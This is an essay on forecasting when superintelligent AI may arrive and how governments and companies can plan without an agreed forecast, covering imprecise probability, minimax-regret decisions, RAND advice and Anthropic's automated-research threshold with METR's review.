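In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. They know of only three ways, and argue that none of them works for the probability of extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases. Car insurers do this well because they have records of many similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change an estimate by only about 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

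A good theory could take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

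Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, though it could be a reason to trust someone's judgement, is little evidence of how well they handle very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first had scored better.

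They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, though they don't object to academics estimating them or companies using them. Governments have to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10 percent is a poor justification.

A reader commenting on the essay makes the good objection that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

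### How far the argument applies to dates

The essay is about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor look more favourably on forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. If a forecaster has predicted several AI milestones well, people have some reason to trust the next prediction. Forecasting extinction also requires a view about what a superintelligence would do and whether people could stop it.

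The problem with small probabilities largely disappears when the disputed probabilities are larger. In the essay's calculation, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/p⁴, where p is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give. By this rough rule, raising p from 1 percent to 30 percent reduces the number of forecasts needed from a hundred million to about a hundred.

Evidence also changes people's forecasts of dates more often than their forecasts of extinction. The tournament's organisers reported that few participants changed their views about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such forecasts mostly reflect what people believed before they took up the subject. People who forecast dates have repeatedly revised their forecasts, many of them after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

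The rest of the argument also applies to forecasts of dates, because they too lack an agreed reference class and a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that assume AGI needs about as much computation as the human brain.

A forecast of an easier milestone still depends on how the milestone is defined. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought the forecast meant little for policy.

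A probability that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 is therefore better grounded than a probability of extinction, but the evidence is still too weak to distinguish 30 percent from 40. Someone could reasonably decline to choose between those figures and still reject 0.01 percent.

### What a published forecast can do

Some people decline to publish a number because a figure such as 15 percent looks like the result of a calculation even when it is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

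A single number can also hide how unsure a forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster considers 0.1, 0.3, 1, 5 and 20 percent equally good estimates of a risk. Standard scoring rules reward reporting the mean, 5.3 percent, although the middle estimate is 1 percent. The mean is the right number for a bet on one event. But someone who hears only "5.3 percent" can't tell that the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 20 percent, and the decimal makes the forecast seem more precise than it is.

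Published forecasts can anchor later ones. The tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts, because waiting until 2100 for the answers was impractical. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly. The forecasts would then converge without new evidence, and outsiders might mistake the convergence for growing knowledge.

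Journalists can report a researcher's guess as news, even if it was made off the record. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) retells how the computer scientist Stuart Russell guessed at a World Economic Forum meeting that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Russell stressed that this was "strictly off the record", but a newspaper article about it appeared less than two hours later. He still continued to make estimates. According to Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, he calls the arrival of superintelligence "inherently unpredictable" in his book but also gives a timeline of about eighty years.

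A forecast can change the event it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but chip companies started using it to plan their research because they expected their competitors to keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts of AGI to have similar effects, since early dates attract money and talent, and late ones may discourage investment.

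Suppose investors will pay for more computing power if forecasters publish a chance of at least 50 percent that AGI will arrive by 2032, and will hold back if the published chance is lower. The true chance is 60 percent if they invest and 20 percent if they hold back. A forecast of either 20 or 60 percent would then be accurate once published, so forecasters could not choose between the two on accuracy alone.

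Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the true chance would be 60 percent if nobody published a forecast, but governments respond to forecasts with restrictions, and each 10 points in the published figure lowers the true chance by 4 points. Publishing 60 percent would then lower the true chance to 36 percent. Only a forecast of about 43 percent would stay accurate after publication, and to find that number, forecasters have to predict how governments will react to the forecast.

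Conditional forecasts reduce this problem. A forecaster can give one probability for a world where governments restrict AI development and another for a world where they don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend this because it also shows decision-makers how their choices might matter. Conditional forecasts help less when many small reactions affect the outcome. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if people did nothing about it, but AI has no such baseline because people are building it.

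These are better reasons to publish a forecast with its range, conditions and reasoning than to publish none, because journalists and investors will use someone else's number if a careful researcher does not supply one.

### Whether acting implies a probability

The main reply to researchers who decline to forecast is that they still have to act, and their actions imply a probability. Suppose preparing for superintelligence costs $1 for every $50 of losses it would prevent if superintelligence arrived. Preparing then saves more than it costs, on average, if the chance of arrival is above 1/50, or 2 percent. Someone who refuses to prepare is acting as if the chance were below 2 percent, even if they never state a number.

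*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point with an aeroplane analogy. If 30 percent of experts say your plane will explode and 70 percent say it won't, their disagreement doesn't justify boarding it.

The reply works best when people agree on the costs. If preparation has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold rises from 2 to 20 percent. If the loss is 50 million instead of 50, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.000002 percent, so even a tiny probability justifies preparing and the forecast no longer affects the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments of this kind to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

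The threshold also doesn't show what the person believes. Two people may refuse to prepare, one because they are confident that the chance is 1 percent and the other because they have no idea what it is. The reply treats them alike, although the second person might change their mind after reading one good study.

### Ranges of probability

Philosophers and statisticians have developed imprecise probability, which can represent the second person's state of mind. It uses a set of probabilities instead of one number, and the set contains every probability that the evidence does not give the person good reason to reject. For example, someone may have good reason to think that a 90 percent chance of superintelligence by 2035 is too high but no reason to prefer 8 percent to 12.

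A bet on a ticket that pays $100 if superintelligence arrives by 2035 shows what the range means in practice. A person with a precise probability of 5 percent would buy the ticket for less than $5 and sell it for more than $5. A person whose range runs from 0.5 to 30 percent would buy it for less than 50 cents and sell it for more than $30. Between those prices, they are not committed to either trade.

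The same range doesn't settle whether to prepare. Preparing costs 1, and it saves an average of 0.25 if the chance is 0.5 percent but 15 if the chance is 30 percent. Because the person's beliefs don't favor either choice, their inaction doesn't show that they believe the chance is below 2 percent.

A range can also show how much evidence would settle whether to prepare. To raise the low end from 0.5 to 2 percent, the person needs evidence about four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. The range would then run from 2 to about 64 percent, which is wider than before, but every probability in it would favour preparing or at least not count against it. To lower the original high end to 2 percent, the person would need evidence about 21 times as likely if superintelligence isn't coming by 2035 as if it is.

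Critics object that ranges leave too many choices undetermined. Suppose someone's range for AGI by 2035 is 30 to 70 percent, and a bookmaker offers two tickets for $45 each. One pays $100 if AGI arrives by then, and the other pays $100 if it doesn't. Each ticket could be a good or a bad buy on its own, so the person may turn both down. But the two together cost $90 and always pay $100, so the person has passed up a certain $10 gain.

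A defender can answer that a sensible person would consider the two tickets together. That works if the person knows both offers are coming. If the second offer is a surprise, the person has to remember the first and take it into account, and the range alone doesn't require that.

A more serious difficulty is that very wide ranges can make learning impossible. Someone whose range includes everything from 0 to 100 percent will still have that range after any ordinary evidence, because no likelihood ratio can move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A narrower range avoids this, but then the person has to defend its endpoints with the precision they avoided in the middle, because the decision can depend on them. If the low end were 2.5 percent instead of 0.5, preparing would be the better choice throughout the range.

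Someone who declines to forecast still has to choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of the options. They need a rule for choosing, and some rules don't require probabilities. Without one, they will probably keep doing what they were already doing.

Aaronson believes he made this mistake. In the 2009 conversation about AI, he said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he did not know whether to expect AI in tens, hundreds or thousands of years. He now thinks he demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and he warns against using ignorance as an excuse to assume that little will change.

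Uncertainty in the exponent, taken literally, would not have favoured the distant future. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the powers of ten between one year and 10,000 years gives a 25 percent chance to the first ten years, far above the 2 percent threshold in the example.

### Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts

A researcher might decline to forecast until the evidence is clearer. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will ever be clear enough for everyone to agree that AGI is near.

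The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

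Yudkowsky expects AI to show many signs of progress but no clear signal that superintelligence is near. Whenever AI succeeds at a task, people can conclude that the task was easier than they thought, as many did with chess. The people closest to a breakthrough may also misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

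Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are striking, and he acknowledges that people also said "decades" when the invention was decades away. He argues that both situations feel the same to someone who doesn't yet see how to make the invention. He thinks people can rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead.

Events since 2017 support part of the argument. METR's assessment of Anthropic is perhaps the closest thing to an alarm so far, but forecasters who studied it closely still disagree about what it implies. Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about how long embarrassment would keep people from saying that AGI was ten years away. He expected it to last until AGI was very close, but by 2023 the Metaculus community was predicting general AI for 2033, and few people now say that AGI has arrived.

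If he is right about the lack of agreement, researchers who say they will answer when the evidence is clear will in effect never answer. Evidence can still be worth acting on without that agreement, just as a person in a smoky room can leave before the others agree that there is a fire.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel that illustrates a drawback of staying quiet. Most of the well-known AI researchers on the panel agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others said nothing. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively suggested putting away dishes without breaking them and scoring 80 or 90 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to. Within months, a new system made a surprisingly large advance on the pronoun test, though it stayed below 80 percent.

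The silence of the two other researchers doesn't show what they believed, so the consensus the audience heard may have existed only among the people willing to speak. When researchers with moderate views decline to forecast, the public average can become more extreme. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 80 privately put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40 percent but decline to say so. Another 15 publicly say 90 percent, and the other five publicly say 5 percent. The public forecasts average 69 percent, while the average for the whole group is 46 percent.

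### Declining compared with a wide distribution

Someone who is very unsure can give a wide probability distribution, as Ord does, instead of declining to forecast. This can still help people make decisions, since a pension fund might ignore a 1 percent chance of transformative AI within five years but plan for Ord's 20 percent.

A refusal to forecast can be useful if it comes with a reason. If a researcher says the question is ill-defined, listeners can ask about a specific milestone instead. If the researcher claims no expertise, they can ask someone else. If the reason is that nobody can justify a number, they also have grounds to be wary of other people's forecasts, including Ord's. A bare "I don't know" could mean any of these, and many listeners will hear it as "not soon".

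A wide distribution can be falsely precise too. Ord's median of 2038 is a single year, and someone with the same evidence might have no reason to prefer it to 2045. They could instead report a range for the median, such as 2033 to 2050, which would commit them to less but still rule out next year and the year 2200 as medians.

A wide distribution doesn't provide an alarm either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that shows the 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls. A forecaster who says so each time has made no mistake, but a listener who waits for the forecast to shorten will get no warning.

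*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and another gives 90 percent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the second forecaster by 4.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the first by 8 to 1. Neither result changes the track record of someone who declined to forecast.

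Ranges can be scored, though less easily than single probabilities. If a forecaster gives a range of 0.5 to 30 percent for each of 100 unrelated events and 45 of them happen, the ranges were too low. A forecaster who always answers "0 to 100 percent" can never fail this test, so a fair comparison must also reward narrower ranges.

Researchers who decline to forecast can still be accountable for their reasons and for the narrower predictions they make. For example, if AI transforms the economy within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will have failed an important test, even though they never gave a date for AGI. A researcher with no opinion about when superintelligence will arrive can also answer Yudkowsky's question to the panel by naming something AI will not be able to do by the end of 2028.

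## Decisions without an agreed forecast

A government that cannot find out whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it. It can compare how each option would work out in either case. Sometimes the same option is sensible under very different forecasts.

### Testing options across many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such decisions, now called robust decision making. Planners often agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes started with the plans:

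1. List the options, including plans that change as evidence comes in.
2. Use a computer model to try each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Look for the conditions in which each option fails.
4. Change the options to fix the worst failures, and test them again.

Planners without an agreed forecast look for an option that works acceptably in most futures and that they can change later, even if another option would do better in the future they consider most likely. They discuss probabilities near the end, once they know which conditions would make a plan fail and only have to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

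RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan failed mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

The method is harder to apply to superintelligence. Engineers have decades of records of rainfall and groundwater, but nobody has tested a model of how superintelligence would arrive or what it would do. A plan can also succeed in every scenario tested and then fail in one that nobody thought to include.

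### An example with three options

Suppose a government can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages. The staged plan begins with cheap steps, such as drafting emergency laws and hiring people who can test AI systems, and expands if warning signs appear. The costs below are invented and include both preparation and any damage.

An option's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest option for that future. If superintelligence comes late, for example, the cheapest option is waiting, which costs 2. Full preparation costs 40, so its regret is 38.

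| Option | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully | 40 | 40 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Wait | 100 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare in stages | 55 | 12 | 15 | 10 | **15** |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that option is to prepare in stages, even though it is not the best option in either future.

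The rule requires no probabilities, but people who have them can check whether they would reach the same answer. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the average costs are:

- prepare fully: 40
- wait: 2 + 98*p*
- prepare in stages: 12 + 43*p*

Staging costs less than waiting if *p* is above 10/55, or about 18 percent, and less than full preparation if *p* is below 28/43, or about 65 percent. An adviser who puts the chance of early arrival at 25 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should therefore both recommend staging.

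Without the staged option, the government would have to choose between waiting and preparing fully. The better choice would switch from the first to the second at 39 percent, and the two advisers would disagree. Adding the staged option did more to settle their dispute than a slightly better forecast would have.

If "early" means within five years, Ord's estimate in Forethought's essay, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI, falls just inside the range. Evidence that raised it to 45 percent would change the forecast a lot but not the decision.

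Outside the range, the best plan depends on the forecast. At a probability of 10 percent, waiting costs 11.8 on average and staging 16.3. At 80 percent, full preparation costs 40 and staging 46.4. Someone with good reasons for either probability should not choose the staged plan just because it has the smallest maximum regret.

### How the costs change the answer

If superintelligence comes early, the cost of 55 for staging is an average that depends on how likely the warning signs are to appear in time. Suppose staging costs 45 with a timely warning and 110 without one, because the government then pays for the first steps and still suffers the full damage. If the warning has a 15 percent chance of failing, the average is about 55.

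If the warning fails slightly more than half the time, the average rises to 80. Staging then has a maximum regret of 40, so full preparation has the lowest maximum regret, at 38. The range of chances of early arrival for which staging has the lowest average cost shrinks to between 33 and 41 percent. If the warning fails more than about 60 percent of the time, staging doesn't have the lowest average cost at any chance of early arrival.

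The choice also depends on how much damage being unprepared would do. If waiting leads to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 when superintelligence comes early, and the other losses stay the same, staging has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 1 percent. The upper limit stays at 65 percent because it depends only on how staging compares with full preparation.

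People who disagree about when superintelligence will come may disagree just as much about these estimates of harm. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will consider 100 too low, and someone who thinks preparation would hold back useful medicine may consider 40 too low. The method can't resolve that dispute, but it is still useful if it shows that they disagree about harm rather than dates.

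### Objections to worst-case rules

Under a worst-case rule, a very unlikely future can determine the choice. In the example, the average cost of 55 combines early arrival with a warning and early arrival without one. If the government treats these as separate futures, staging has a regret of 5 with a warning and 70 without one. Its largest regret is then 70, the highest of the three options, and the rule selects full preparation.

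If early arrival has a 20 percent chance and the warning fails 15 percent of the time, early arrival without a warning has a 3 percent chance. Adding that possibility alone reverses the choice, even though nothing about the world has changed and staging still has the lowest average cost. A government could also reverse the choice by adding an even more remote future in which full preparation provokes a war.

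The choice under minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody following the rule would choose. For example, we could add a worldwide ban on AI research to the options for the original two futures, with a loss of 10 if superintelligence would otherwise come early and 200 if it would come late. The ban's largest regret is 198, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But its low loss in the early future raises the regret of staging there from 15 to 45, so the rule now favors full preparation, whose largest regret is 38.

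Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad avoids this second problem, but it considers only each option's worst outcome. In the original table, this rule selects full preparation, whose worst figure is 40, however unlikely early arrival is.

These are good reasons not to apply any worst-case rule mechanically. Planners can check which future determines the answer, and leave that future out if everyone considers its probability negligible. This requires at least a rough judgement of probability, but people can agree on "well below 1 percent" more easily than they can agree on whether the figure is 30 or 40 percent.

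### RAND's advice to policymakers

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AGI. They advise governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, especially plausible, serious ones that nobody is ready for.

Without an agreed forecast, governments can still compare the harm from preparing too late with the expense of preparing too early. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it happens in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and monitoring that were useful anyway.

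That comparison understates the drawbacks of preparation. Badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to defend almost any additional spending on safety. Hidden losses like these would make 40 too low a figure for full preparation in the three-option example.

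They therefore separate measures that are useful on any timeline, such as expertise in testing AI systems, from measures that depend on one. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make most sense if advanced AI is near, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that it is not. For the timing of each kind of policy, they suggest different evidence:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
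| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When job losses or falling wages appear, using systems built beforehand | Governments can measure these effects, but new benefit systems take years to set up |

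The advice on workers is the most fragile, because it assumes that disruption will take years. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI automates many kinds of office work at once, retraining may fail for lack of comparable jobs. They also accept that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They recommend starting immediately with what can be done quickly.

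Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose triggers in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They want these triggers to prompt governments to reconsider a plan, and are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically.

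This history is only weak evidence against automatic responses. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed those exams, so their inaction does not show what they would have done if they had made such a promise. The better argument for flexibility is that people cannot foresee the circumstances in which a trigger will go off, so a response chosen years earlier may be wrong.

### Spreading work across early and late arrival

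A group can pursue several plans at once. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that people working on the risks of AI should divide their efforts between preparing for early and late arrival. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible timeline is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

He recommends putting somewhat more work into early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared for it. Suppose 100 people are available, early arrival has a 20 percent chance, and each doubling of the people working on a scenario brings the same amount of progress. If progress is equally valuable in both scenarios, the best split is 20 people on early arrival and 80 on late arrival. If progress is twice as valuable in the early scenario, the best split is about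 33 and 67.

Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little about early arrival, and that people already working on AI safety may do too little about late arrival, though he admits he doesn't know how everyone in that second group spends their time. Late arrival also calls for different plans. By 2035 the leading companies and politicians may have changed, and American limits on chip exports may have backfired by giving China 13 years to develop its own industry. A plan that depends on persuading one company's current chief executive could be excellent if arrival comes in 2028 but useless if it comes in 2035.

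Some of the most valuable projects are slow. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. If there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, the book's expected value falls to about 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. The book is still the better choice if, before that reduction, it is more than 1.25 times as valuable as a project that pays off immediately.

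That calculation is sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of arrival within five years is 45 percent, the book has to be about 1.8 times as valuable. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. That figure would be lower for people who have since moved their forecasts earlier, though a slow project with a large enough payoff can still be the best choice.

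Another reason to favour work that pays off soon is that one more person probably makes a bigger difference to AI safety now than later, when Ord expects more people to be working on it. He thinks this reason sometimes matters more than the risk that slower work will finish too late.

### A trigger at Anthropic

Staged plans need a trigger for moving to the next stage, and one company has written down a trigger for AI that speeds up its own development. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, models reach the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

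- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

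Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year, which takes more than making researchers twice as productive. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold of dangerous capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, partly because it did not want to stop while competitors continued.

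The company now plans measures such as more ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. The company must also get an outside review if its report on models past the threshold leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. It does not have to stop training when a model crosses the threshold.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends flexibility because AI changes fast and people should be able to improve a policy that no longer makes sense. It accepts that vague rules make it easier for a company to convince itself of the answer that suits it. That risk is especially serious at Anthropic, which both earns money from its models and decides whether they have crossed the threshold.

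### Whether the threshold has been crossed

Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out that its wording was unclear. By August the remaining problem was measurement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

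METR calculated from the private report that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". Both were accurate, but a reader who saw only the public wording might have thought the threshold was not yet close.

In its November review, METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further the next day, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Cotra had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

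Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording well. The policy only requires it to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and METR thought AI was probably the main cause. Even Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, below 50 percent, could meet that condition.

Anthropic's own position changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then told them on November 10 that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to a document published on November 9, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

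The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But they show that this trigger still requires a forecast. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so two people with the same measurements can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed if they expect different things from the next model.

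### When the trigger is hard to measure

The estimate of how much progress has sped up depends on the normal rate used for comparison. Suppose a capability score rose by 30 points in the past year. If the normal rate is 15 points a year, the pace has doubled, but if it is 18, the pace is 1.67 times as fast. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

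The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding newer internal ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR found that most of the alternative analyses, with results from 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well. Whether a strict threshold of 2 was met would therefore depend on choices unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

A company should wait until it is 95 percent sure that the threshold has been crossed only if unnecessary precautions would do at least 19 times as much harm as missing a real crossing. If unnecessary precautions would do 10 units of harm and missing a real crossing would do 50, the company should act when the chance of a crossing is above 10/60, or about 17 percent. METR's central estimate of about 2 implies a far higher chance than that.

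Another solution is to set the trigger below the level that causes concern. Suppose measurements are typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.3, with errors spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 2, a trigger set at 2 fails to go off half the time. A trigger set at 1.4 fails only about 9 percent of the time, but it also causes more false alarms. If the true value is 1.2, the lower trigger goes off 28 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a trigger set at 2.

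False alarms matter less if the response imposes little burden. Anthropic's policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, an estimate of 1.4 could lead to an outside audit, and an estimate of 1.7 to tighter limits on what AI systems may do without supervision.

Outsiders also need enough evidence to check the decision. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. A reviewer who sees the private data can reduce this problem, though a second reviewer might interpret the same ambiguous evidence differently than METR did.

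A review can be correct and still come late. METR's review of the models from July 15 came almost four months after that date. A company progressing at twice the normal pace would make nearly eight months' worth of normal progress in that time. Precautions that take a year to put in place, such as protecting a company's models from foreign intelligence services, therefore need a much earlier trigger than those that take a month, such as an audit.
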